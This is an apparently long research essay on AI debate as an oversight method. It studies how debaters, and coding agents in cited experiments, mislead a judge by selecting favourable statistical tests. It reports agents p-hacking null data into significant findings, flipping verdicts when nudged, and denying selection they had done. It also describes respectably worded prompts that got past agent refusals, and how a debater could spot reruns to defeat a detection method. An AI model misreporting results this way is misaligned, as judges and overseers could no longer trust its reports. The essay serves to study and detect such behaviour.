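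The usual correction for multiple tests would help this debater. To allow for 20 tests, the judge might lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%. This would reduce the power of the stronger test from 80% to about 37%, and that of the weaker test from 10% to less than 1%.

The judge could protect itself by asking how precise the estimate is. With 20 questions per copy, a 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate extends about 24 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the data cannot rule out a large benefit or a large harm. With 1,000 questions, it extends about three points. But if the questions are too easy, the test can give a narrow interval around a tiny change, and the judge would still learn little about how the documents affect harder questions.

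### Influencing a judge who knows about the choice

Choosing the test gives a debater some influence even over a perfectly rational judge who knows exactly how the test works and discounts it if it is weak or biased. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible.

The prosecutor and the judge agree that the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (Convicting at exactly 50% is an assumption of the model.) The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees his choice, and he must report the result honestly.

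With no investigation, the judge never convicts. An investigation that always revealed the truth would give a 30% conviction rate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant but also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. For 100 defendants, the average results are:

| | Incriminating result | Exonerating result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
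| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 defendants with an incriminating result are guilty, so the judge's belief that each is guilty rises to exactly 50% and she convicts them all. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

No other investigation can do better for the prosecutor. A rational judge's beliefs must average the 30% she started with, since otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her. If she convicts a share c of defendants, and believes each of them is at least 50% likely to be guilty, then c × 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3, so c is at most 60%. The prosecutor therefore does best when an incriminating result makes the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt and as many defendants as possible receive that result.

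This investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 whom the evidence clears, which is 70% of the total. She would also have been right 70% of the time if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

A debater could come close to this in the running example. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the documents help as much as version B assumes. The debater proposes a test in which the claim passes if the copy trained with the documents gives at least four fewer wrong answers out of 1,000, and the judge learns only whether it passed. The claim passes about 99% of the time if the documents help and 42% of the time if they don't, so a pass moves a rational judge from 30% to just over 50%. In version A, the dishonest debater now wins 42% of the time, compared with 5% under the usual significance threshold.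 The judge could take away much of this advantage by asking for the counts, because 40 fewer wrong answers would be much stronger evidence than four fewer.

### What the prosecutor's advantage depends on

A stricter judge limits the prosecutor's influence but does not remove it. If she required 90% confidence to convict, then by the same reasoning he could win convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of cases, still above the 30% that the full truth would produce. Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he does not underestimate that aversion. If he aimed to raise her belief in guilt to 50% and she required 60%, she would never convict.

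The prosecutor must also know what the judge believed beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops that assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. An AI debater probably knows more than that, since it may have trained on many verdicts from the same judge.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is also the only persuader in the model, and he has full control over what evidence the judge receives. His plan could fail if an unexpected witness testified or if an opponent ran another test, and a debate does include an opponent.

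The model already assumes honest reporting, so requiring it does not solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow say medical trials fit this assumption, since researchers must register the design before enrolling anyone. They also show that the persuader could not gain more under any other rules of communication, including rules that let him hide results. Secrecy therefore could not raise the conviction rate above 60% against a perfectly rational judge with these beliefs. But Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory concerns decision makers who understand how the information was produced and update their beliefs correctly. Secrecy helps a debater more against a judge who takes the evidence at face value.

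The theory also explains why weak tests suit one side. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains nothing by informing a judge who would choose the persuader's preferred action anyway. When the judge rejects any claim that lacks significant evidence, the debater who denies the claim is already winning and wants the judge to learn as little as possible, so a test with 10% power is close to ideal for that debater.

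### When selected evidence is more informative

A judge who knows how a debater selected its evidence can sometimes learn more from it than from evidence chosen at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a judge who sees one random observation with a judge who sees the best of several and knows how many there were. Which judge is better off depends on how the observations vary by chance.

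Selection helps the judge when variation is normal (bell-shaped). Suppose the dishonest debater in version A must run all 20 specifications and show the one with the smallest p-value. A judge who knows this can keep the false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value of about 0.0026 instead of 0.05. In version B, the best of the 20 results would miss this stricter threshold less than once in 10,000 times, whereas a single random test would miss the 0.05 threshold 20% of the time. This works because, under normal variation, chance rarely produces very large results, even in the best of 20 tests.

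Selection reduces a test's power when the variation is exponential, because large results due to chance are then more common. If a single random observation gives 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, showing the best of 20 observations reduces the power to about 57% at the same rate. With this type of variation, a result far beyond the threshold is no better evidence than one just past it.

The effect on the judge also depends on how the debater selects. A debater that stops searching at its first significant result shows the judge a random result from above the threshold, not its best one. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation and find that, when the variation is normally distributed, it harms the judge even though picking the best result helps.

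Their 2017 paper considers a researcher who chooses where to run a trial. A treatment has an effect of 0 or 1 in Milan and, independently, 0 or 1 in Copenhagen, with even chances. A judge must decide whether the average effect across both cities is large enough to justify adopting it. The trial treats one person, whose outcome is the local effect plus a baseline that is also 0 or 1 with even chances. The researcher secretly learns the effect in one city. If it is 1, he runs the trial there, and otherwise he tries the other city. The judge expects this and adjusts her estimate of the average effect:

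| Trial outcome | Random city: probability | Random city: judge's estimate | Chosen city: probability | Chosen city: judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.67 |

Choosing the city makes favourable results more common but less convincing, and unfavourable results rarer but more convincing. This hurts a demanding judge, who needs strong favourable evidence to adopt the treatment. If she required an estimate of 0.7, no result from a chosen city could persuade her. The choice helps a lenient judge, who would adopt the treatment by default and needs to know when not to.

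These benefits depend on the judge knowing about the selection. An earlier draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* shows that uncertainty about how many observations the debater chose from tends to reduce them. It also finds that an unsuspecting judge can sometimes do as well or better when the debater picks the best of two observations. An unsuspecting judge does much worse in the running example, where it would accept the false claim 64% of the time after the debater searches all 20 tests.

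People do not always adjust correctly for selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* reports a laboratory test of this kind of model. People playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, although the theory predicted that this would sometimes hurt them. It would therefore be risky to assume that a debate judge will correct for selection just because it could.

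### Where legitimate advocacy ends

Every debater is rewarded for winning, so an honest one will also choose tests that favour its side. If its answer is true, choosing the most favourable valid test may help the judge.

Suppose the honest debater in version B asks for about 1,750 questions per copy instead of 1,000. This raises the test's power from 80% to 95%, which improves the debater's chance of winning. But the larger test would also give stronger evidence against the claim if the claim were false. A significant result would favour the claim by 19 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and a non-significant result would count against it by 19 to 1 instead of 4.75 to 1. The false-positive rate would stay at 5%.

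The same debater could instead use the confounded comparison, in which one copy also gets extra training. It would almost certainly win and the verdict would be correct, but it would usually have won even if the documents did nothing. The judge can distinguish this test from the larger one without knowing the debater's intentions, by asking how often each test would favour the debater if the debater's claim were false. The rate is 5% for the larger test, 80% for the confounded one, and 90% for the weak test in version B, where the debater claims that there is no effect. Mayo's view that a test should have a good chance of exposing a false claim leads to the same question.

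A fair test is harder to distinguish from a biased one when the effect varies between models. Suppose the documents help 12 of 20 models and do nothing for the other eight, and the debater tests the model that benefits most. If the leaf claim is that the documents can help some model, this is a fair test. If the claim is that they help on average across all 20, the claim is true, but the test measures only the largest effect, and the judge will overestimate the benefit. A debater that knows about the eight failures and leaves them out is withholding evidence that the judge needs.

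According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, the law lets a prosecutor decide whom to subpoena and which tests to order, but the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires him to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Debate could adopt a similar rule, under which debaters choose their tests freely but must disclose all the results. This would forbid hidden searches, but it would still allow the investigation that gets 60% of defendants convicted when only 30% are guilty.

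Di Tillio and colleagues describe French teaching examinations in which candidates draw two subjects at random and pick the one they prefer. This is fair because the examiners know what the candidates could choose from and can allow for this when marking. A debater's choice of test is also fair if the judge knows the alternatives and how the debater chose among them, and if every alternative tests the leaf claim.

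In training, the same model may argue for a true answer in one debate and a false answer in the next. If it wins with a confounded test when it is right, training rewards it for using confounded tests, and it can use them again when it is wrong. So a rule about which tests are acceptable has to apply equally to both debaters.

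## Whether AI research agents select their analyses

A debater that selects its evidence must be able to produce many analyses and have a reason to prefer some of them. Experiments with AI systems that do research provide evidence about both. Most of these systems are coding agents, language models that can read files, write programs and run them. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, used coding agents regularly.

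An agent may be able to search through many specifications but do so only when a user encourages it. If it picks a favourable result after a user asks for one, it is following an instruction, and it may behave quite differently when the request is neutral. Training that rewards it for winning debates may change its behaviour again.

### How widely agents can search

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question on which human researchers had disagreed. The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each agent planned the study, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. In an earlier study, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same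 hypothesis on the same data.

| | 20 of the human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Range | 1 to 54 | 14 to 107 | 2 to 58 |
| Significant and in line with the hypothesis | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Significant in the opposite direction | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |

At these rates, an average Claude Code run contained about ten significant results supporting the hypothesis and two in the opposite direction, so a debater on either side could have cited a significant result. The agents listed their estimates in a table, so they were exploring openly rather than selecting, but a selective debater needs the same ability to produce many estimates.

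The agents also ran analyses that the human teams had not. Alizadeh and colleagues made about 857,000 comparisons between specifications from different groups, and no agent's specification matched a human team's on all 174 recorded choices. An opponent who had studied every published analysis of these data would therefore still encounter unfamiliar ones in a debate.

Agents can also make choices within a method that someone else has described. In a second experiment, the two agents tried to reproduce 72 published results from a 2014 study of the same question. They succeeded with the original code. With only the written description of the method, they almost never matched the exact figures, and they got both the direction and the significance right for 69% of the results (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). This was partly because four decisions appeared only in the code, including how to treat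 a number that stood for "no answer" in the income data and how to group levels of education. Different readings changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents. A debater that announces its method in a paragraph may keep similar freedom.

### Asking for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues tested how often agents would report an effect that did not exist. They simulated 100 data sets from a trial of an employment support programme, each with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, each at 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of these outcomes. A codebook set out the general method but left the agent to choose the outcome, the follow-up date, any restrictions on the sample and the exact regression.

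The prompt invited the agent to explore the data and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, but it did not ask for a significant result. On data of this kind, four leading agents still reported a significant result in between 54% and 98% of cases, whereas a test chosen in advance would have produced one in 5%.

The formula for multiple comparisons gives a sense of how much searching this represents. A judge who knows these rates can also work out the most that such a finding could be worth, by assuming that the agent would always find something when an effect was real:

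| Source of the finding | Significant when there is no effect | Number of independent tests with the same rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Judge's confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test named in advance | 5% | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 | 1.9 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 | 1.1 | 53% |
| The agent with the highest rate | 98% | 76 | 1.02 | Just over 50% |

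There were 18 outcome measures, counting both dates. If the outcomes were independent, testing each in one fixed way and reporting the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time. It would do so less often if some outcomes, such as working hours and earnings, are correlated. Opus 5.5 could have reached its rate just by choosing among outcomes. The agents with higher rates almost certainly made other choices too, such as looking within subgroups.

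The request mildly encouraged selection. Picking the strongest lead for a follow-up study is sensible, and a careful human analyst might do the same, but it is a mistake to report that lead with a p-value that isn't adjusted for the selection.

The agents showed some awareness of this problem and tried to correct their results for multiple comparisons. Gunsilius and colleagues found that these corrections did not work, because the agents had also used the data to decide which analyses to correct for. In the running example, suppose a debater looks at all 20 specifications, shortlists the five with the smallest p-values, and corrects for five tests by lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 1%. In version A, it still has an 18% chance of a false positive, even though it appears to the judge to have used a stricter standard than necessary.

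### Telling the agent which answer to favour

Alizadeh and colleagues used a more direct nudge on the immigration question. They ran each agent 20 more times, instructing it to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 18 of these 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the ordinary prompt.

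Its estimates changed far less. The share that were significant in the hypothesised direction rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The nudge hardly affected Codex, whose supportive verdicts rose from three to five.

Claude Code could change its verdict without changing its estimates because the estimates were mixed. Most were not significant, some supported the hypothesis and a few contradicted it. Some plans counted the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six survey questions showed a significant negative effect. Without such a rule, an agent can emphasise that most estimates lean in the predicted direction and call that support.

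Alizadeh and colleagues explain the shift mainly by this kind of omission. They found fewer verdict rules in the plans that Claude Code wrote after the nudge, and far fewer conclusions that referred back to one:

| Claude Code, 20 runs with each prompt | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with no verdict rule | 9 | 12 |
| Supportive verdicts among these | 2 | At least 10 |
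| Plans with a verdict rule | 11 | 8 |
| Supportive verdicts among these | 0 | 6 to 8 |
| Conclusions that quote a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |

The counts in the fourth row follow from the totals, and they suggest that leaving the rule out of the plan explains only part of the rise in supportive verdicts. Only three more plans lacked a rule after the nudge, too few to account for 16 more supportive verdicts. At least six of the eight runs that started with a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the 11 before the nudge. The larger change came at the end, when the agent wrote its conclusion without going back to the rule. A written rule therefore gives a judge little protection if the agent that wrote it also decides whether to apply it.

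In three runs, Claude Code loosened its standard instead. In one, it decided that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the right direction amounted to support, although estimates from the same data are not independent evidence. In another, its main test was not significant, and it adopted a more lenient way of counting.

The evidence on Codex is less clear than its verdicts suggest. Its share of significant results against the hypothesis fell from 16% to 5% after the nudge. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the nudge did not steer its choice of specifications, but a one-sided search would also produce fewer opposing results. With 20 runs and overlapping confidence intervals, the fall could equally be chance.

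### How biased human analysts differed

Human researchers with strong views showed a different pattern on the same data. The teams had recorded their attitudes to immigration policy beforehand, so Alizadeh and colleagues could compare the 24 teams most opposed to immigration with 24 in the middle. The opposed teams' estimates were slightly more negative, averaging −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for the middle group. But two of the 24 teams in each group concluded that the hypothesis was supported, so the bias did not change how often teams reached that conclusion.

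An earlier reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau had traced the human bias to particular choices. Teams opposed to immigration tended to measure it by the number of immigrants already living in a country, use a narrower set of countries, and analyze answers to a single survey question. Each choice was defensible, but together they changed the estimate.

The nearest equivalent for the agents was a prompt telling them that they believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies. The prompt had no detectable effect on either agent's average estimate. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases are small enough to be due to chance. The agents did not make the choices that distinguished the biased human teams. Gunsilius and colleagues also report that giving the latest models a persona no longer seems to steer their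 analysis.

Claude Code barely responded to a stated belief but responded strongly to an instruction to select. The human teams received no such instruction, and might also have changed their verdicts if they had.

The small change in Claude Code's estimates is compatible with the high rates of false findings that Gunsilius and colleagues observed, because the two experiments measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every estimate an agent produced, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report, which is the one a debate judge would see. An agent could run the same 50 specifications with or without a nudge, leaving the average unchanged, and still report a different result in each case.

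### Requests that sound respectable

An agent may refuse an openly improper request but accept a more polite version of it. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment by Asher and colleagues that tested this on four published political science data sets, all with null or near-null results. Two coding agents analysed the data under eight prompts, one for each combination of two research framings and four levels of pressure.

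Neither ordinary prompts nor an explicit demand for significant results changed the agents' estimates. The agents refused the demand, calling it scientific misconduct. But they searched systematically through specifications when a prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The estimates then grew most in the studies whose design left the analyst the most freedom, as would be expected when there are more specifications to choose from.

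The successful prompt worked because it resembled good practice. Reporting how an estimate varies across reasonable specifications is a standard way to show that it is robust. The procedure becomes selective only if the analyst then reports the highest estimate as the finding.

Such requests could often arise in ordinary research. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives the example of a senior researcher who asks an agent to make sure that a reproduction matches the published result. A journal might ask an agent to verify that results reproduce instead of asking what the code produces. If the published effect is 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03, but the code gives 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, the agent should report the difference. If it instead tries other defensible specifications until one comes close to 0.18, the outcome is "specification search laundered through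 the language of analytical robustness".

A debater could use the same language on a judge, saying "We checked several reasonable specifications, and the effect reaches four percentage points." This may be true, and it may sound more careful than a claim based on one test. The judge would need to ask how many specifications the debater checked and what the others showed.

### Pressure on the interpretation of a fixed result

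Balani and Panda also ran an experiment in which the model had no analyses to search through. They gave it a finished summary of results and varied only the instructions for interpreting them. There were four summaries: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by a confounder, a null result from a well-powered study, and a null result from an underpowered study. The model answered 30 times for each combination of summary and instruction. A second language model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each answer misstated what the data showed.

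| Instruction | Real effect | Confounded result | Null result, good power | Null result, low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the results neutrally | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Be completely honest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Search hard for anything positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Be as critical as possible | 97% | 0% | 7% | 70% |

The behavior behind the 97% figure resembles the dishonest debater's task in version B. The model cast doubt on a consistent and highly significant effect without inventing any numbers. It objected to the sample size or to how similar the effects were across tasks, and critics can raise objections like these against almost any study.

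The 100% figure is more surprising, because the model had been told to look for favorable results. Most of its answers correctly declined to claim a positive effect and mentioned the small sample. But they wrongly called the result a credible null, when the study was too weak to show whether an effect existed. This familiar mistake helps a debater with a weak test, and here the model made it without any incentive.

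None of the 120 answers misstated the confounded result, whatever the instruction. The summary showed that the effect disappeared after a check on response length, which probably made the result hard to misstate. If so, a judge or an opponent gains a lot by getting the relevant check into the record.

These percentages depend heavily on the second model's judgement. Balani and Panda cite evidence that framing can also affect such judges, and the distinction between "no evidence of an effect" and "evidence of no effect" is subtle. All 30 answers in a cell concerned the same summary, so the experiment covers four examples rather than four broad classes of data. The instruction to be critical told the model to focus exclusively on weaknesses, so a model that gave a one-sided answer was partly doing what it was told.

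### Behaviour without a nudge

The agents in these experiments mostly behaved well when given neutral requests. Claude Code and Codex supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% and 15% of ordinary runs, and 8 of 72 human teams (11%) had also supported it. The agents that Asher and colleagues tested produced stable estimates. The model in Balani and Panda's experiment misstated the results in only one of 120 neutral runs.

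Agreement with human researchers is limited reassurance, though, because they also follow forking paths, letting the data influence which analysis they choose. Stable average estimates over many runs on one data set do not rule out selective analysis either, because an agent might choose the analysis that makes the data look strongest every time. To detect this, an experimenter has to change the data and see whether the agent's choice of analysis changes too.

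Selection does not explain every bad result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the right answer, which it calls intelligence, from the analyst's integrity under pressure. According to the paper, work on p-hacking and motivated reasoning has tended to assume that leading researchers are capable enough and go wrong because of pressure. That assumption is less safe for AI agents. Kasirzadeh found that two open-source AI research systems chose benchmarks inappropriately, which could have been due to a preference for benchmarks they could easily do well on or to bad judgement. Either would mislead a debate judge, but rewarding debaters for winning would strengthen the preference, while better models might correct the bad judgement.

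An agent's own account of its work is not enough to establish whether it selected its analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected strongly among analyses while claiming that they had not.

### Measuring selection by rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a way to measure selection that doesn't use what the agent says about itself. It works because an experimenter can reset an AI agent, unlike a person, and run it again on different data.

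In the running example, suppose a debater reports one specification with a p-value of 0.04. The experimenter draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the debater's code on each. The specification looks at least as favourable as it did originally in some subsamples, with a p-value of 0.04 or less, and less favourable in the rest. The experimenter then gives the subsamples to fresh copies of the debater, with the original instructions, and records how often they choose the same specification.

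If the copies choose it equally often in both groups, the choice did not depend on the result, and the p-value can stand. Suppose instead that they choose it for 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. If the claim is false, favourable data turn up 4% of the time, so the overall rate of choosing this specification is

0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.216

The debater is therefore about 2.8 times (0.60/0.216) as likely to choose the specification when it looks good as it is overall. Gunsilius and colleagues call this ratio the selection multiplier. Multiplying the reported p-value by it gives a corrected value of about 0.11, which is no longer significant. In their simulations, the correction reduced the false-positive rate to nearly 5%.

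The method also gave varied results on data from real studies. Agents given data from a well-known study of minimum wages were asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification whatever the data showed. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A multiplier of that size would raise a p-value of 0.04 to about 0.10.

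The method could work on a debater, since the judge does not need to understand how the debater searches, but it requires running the agent many times. In one set of simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues planned 240 reruns for each original analysis, and they checked the logs of 24,542 sessions in all. The method also requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often, which is less likely when it has very many analyses to choose from.

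A debater that recognised a rerun could defeat the method by always choosing its original specification, which would make its choice seem independent of the data. In early trials, agents did notice that the sample sizes in the codebook did not match the subsamples, and the experimenters had to change the codebook to match. The method also assumes that the test would be valid if nobody had selected it, so it does not protect against a confounded comparison or a measure of the wrong thing.

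### From research agents to debaters

None of these agents had an opponent or a judge to persuade, and none had been rewarded in training for winning. The results on ability carry over to debate fairly directly, because a debater built on the same model could write and run the same analyses. The rates of selection are harder to apply to debate, because training against a capable opponent might teach a debater to avoid selections that the opponent can expose, and might also teach it to select in ways that are harder to notice.

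A debater's ordinary instructions already resemble the stronger nudges. They assign it an answer and ask it to make the best case for that answer, much like the prompt that raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 2 to 18. The agents' refusals would probably give little protection. An agent that refuses a demand for significance because it sees the demand as misconduct has no such reason to refuse to argue that the documents lower the error rate, since a debater is supposed to argue for its assigned answer. Asher and colleagues had to write the acceptable-sounding wording that got past the refusals, but a debater in training could arrive at similar reasoning by itself if that reasoning led to more wins.

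The debate format helps against the kind of shift seen in Claude Code's written conclusions, because in a debate the judge draws the conclusion. A judge who has the full table of estimates and a verdict rule can ignore a debater's summary. The behaviour that Gunsilius and colleagues measured is more dangerous, because there the debater has already selected the number that reaches the judge.

The differences between models are also too large for designers of debates to rely on published rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol responded very differently to the same request, and Gunsilius and colleagues cite work suggesting that findings about particular models' behaviour soon go out of date. Designers would have to test their own debaters after training, and simulated data suit this well because the true answer is known. They could give the debaters data with no effect and count how often they show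 the judge a significant result, then repeat the test with a real effect and debaters assigned to deny it. Running these tests on the same model before and after debate training would show how much of the selection came from the reward.

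## Whether the opposing debater can undo the selection

Two debaters with opposite interests might correct each other's selections without any extra rules. If one presents a lucky or biased test, the other gains by attacking it, and a debater that expects the attack has less reason to choose its evidence selectively.

This argument depends on four premises. The opponent must recognise that a test may have been selected. It must have a good answer, such as a test that points the other way or evidence that the other debater searched for a favourable test. The judge must be able to weigh the test against the answer. And the debate must have enough time, words and computing power for the exchange.

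No published experiment appears to have tested the argument directly, by letting two debaters choose statistical tests and measuring how often the judge is right. The available evidence comes from debates about pictures, stories, programs and detective puzzles, and from economists' models of trials.

### Choosing which pixels to reveal

The 2018 image experiment by Irving and colleagues comes closest, because its debaters choose which true evidence the judge sees. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both see the whole picture, and they take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge sees only those pixels, which are always real and must belong to the digit rather than the background.

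The judge is a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random pixels of this kind. It identifies 59.4% of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2% from four. The debaters are search programs that try 10,000 continuations before each move and can check how the judge would respond to them.

Irving and colleagues compared two sets of rules. Under the first, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. Under the second, the liar must name its false digit at the start, and the winner is the debater whose digit the judge finds more likely.

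| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest debater wins if the liar names no digit | Honest debater wins if the liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Even under the first set of rules, the judge does better with two opposed debaters than with random pixels. Naming the digit first cuts the liar's success further, from 40% to 15% with four pixels and from 26% to 11% with six. The liar could still choose the best lie, because Irving and colleagues played nine games for each picture, one for each false digit, and gave the liar the win if it won any of them.

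Making the liar commit to a digit helps because it leaves the honest debater with less to disprove. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which pixels its opponent reveals, then steer the judge towards any wrong digit that still fits, so the honest debater must rule out nine digits with two or three pixels. Once the liar has committed to an 8, for example, the honest debater only needs to reveal pixels that do not fit an 8.

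The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could not reveal background pixels. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have to show an empty spot where an 8 has ink. In version A of the running example, the honest debater argues that the documents have no effect, and it is in a similar position if the judge gives weight only to significant results.

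Experiments differ from pixels in ways that mostly favour the liar. Two debaters over an image both see the whole image, so each knows everything the other could reveal, but a debater that runs experiments may have run tests its opponent has never seen. Test results also vary by chance, while a pixel stays the same, and a debater can keep producing new results.

The image result is also only indirect support for making debaters commit to a test, because the liar committed to a conclusion but could still choose its pixels. In the running example, both debaters have already committed to a conclusion but can still choose among the 20 specifications.

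### Recognising a selected test

The judge may know too little to suspect a reasonable-looking test, but the opponent is usually as capable as the debater that chose it. Irving and colleagues say that debate depends on the debaters being roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger debater might tell lies the other cannot refute. Their solution is to use two copies of the same model. The opposing copy could list the same 20 specifications, predict which ones will favor its opponent's claim, and recognize that searching through them often produces a p-value of about 0.04.

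But two copies with equal ability may have different information. If one has run 20 experiments before the debate, the other cannot tell this from the single result presented. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Reading activations could reveal a plan to show the best of 20 tests, but probably not an earlier search from which only one result was saved. An opponent that discovers a search this way still needs evidence that the judge can check.

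The opponent can't undo the selection just by treating every test as selected, because the judge learns nothing from that accusation if every debater makes it. The accusation is easy to make, and the dishonest debater in version B would make it even against an honest debater that had run only one test.

Opponents also overlook evidence that is available to them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read, and supported their answers with genuine quotations they chose. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who defended a wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest side had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Most of these debaters came from a university debating team, and they could search the whole story.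 According to the paper, such mistakes should become rarer as debaters improve. This is plausible for AI systems too, although the GPT-4 debaters in the study did no better than a single GPT-4 adviser.

An opponent should find it easier to recognise a badly designed test than a lucky one. If one copy of the model trained for longer than the other, the opponent can see this in the description of the experiment, but a lucky test can have the same description as an honest one.

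### Answering one selected test with another

In version A, the dishonest debater searches the menu and shows a significant result. The honest debater's natural reply is to show a test that is not significant, which is easy to find because each specification has a 95% chance of producing one.

However, one non-significant result does not cancel out a significant one. At 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, while a non-significant one divides them by only 4.75. A judge who takes one of each at face value is 77% confident in the false claim. The honest debater would need two non-significant results to bring that below 50%, and three would bring it to 13%.

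The honest debater could not prove its case with a significant result of its own either. If it looked for a test in which the documents appear to raise the error rate, it would have a 64% chance of finding one. But it claims that the documents do nothing, so this result would be as false as its opponent's. At most, the debater could show that the menu produces significant results in both directions, as one would expect from luck.

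The dishonest debater in version B can reply with non-significant results too. It has a 99% chance of finding at least one on the menu and a 93% chance of finding at least two. So when the judge sees one significant test and one that is not, the useful question is how often this happens in each version:

| What the judge sees | Probability if the documents help | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the claim, from even odds |
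|---|---|---|---|---|
| One significant and one non-significant test, neither selected | 16% | 4.75% | 3.4 | 77% |
| A significant test that one side found by searching the menu | Over 99% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| The same, plus a non-significant test that the other side found by searching | 99% | 64% | 1.5 | 61% |

The opponent's selected test gives the judge almost no information, because the opponent could find such a test whether the claim was true or false. The judge is left with split evidence, and any simple rule for handling a split favours the dishonest debater in one version. If a split counts as support for the claim, the dishonest debater in version A wins 64% of the time. If it counts against the claim, the dishonest debater in version B wins 99% of the time.

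Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in debates about simulations that involve chance. A debater can answer a misleading sample by showing another plausible sample that suggests a different answer. They warn that a dishonest debater may also succeed with this tactic against reasonable samples.

### Replies that do more than a counter-test

The honest debater can do better by showing the results of all 20 specifications. In version A, there is a 98% chance that at most three are significant, whereas in version B an average of 16 are. The full table is therefore enough to tell the two versions apart, and the honest debater doesn't have to prove that anyone searched.

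However, the debaters may disagree about what belongs in the table, which weakens this reply. In version B, the dishonest debater could insist on adding 30 tests with 10% power. On average, three of these would be significant, so the judge would see 19 significant results out of 50 instead of 16 out of 20. A judge who allows for the power of each test would still find strong support for the claim, but one who expects most of the tests to be significant would reject it.

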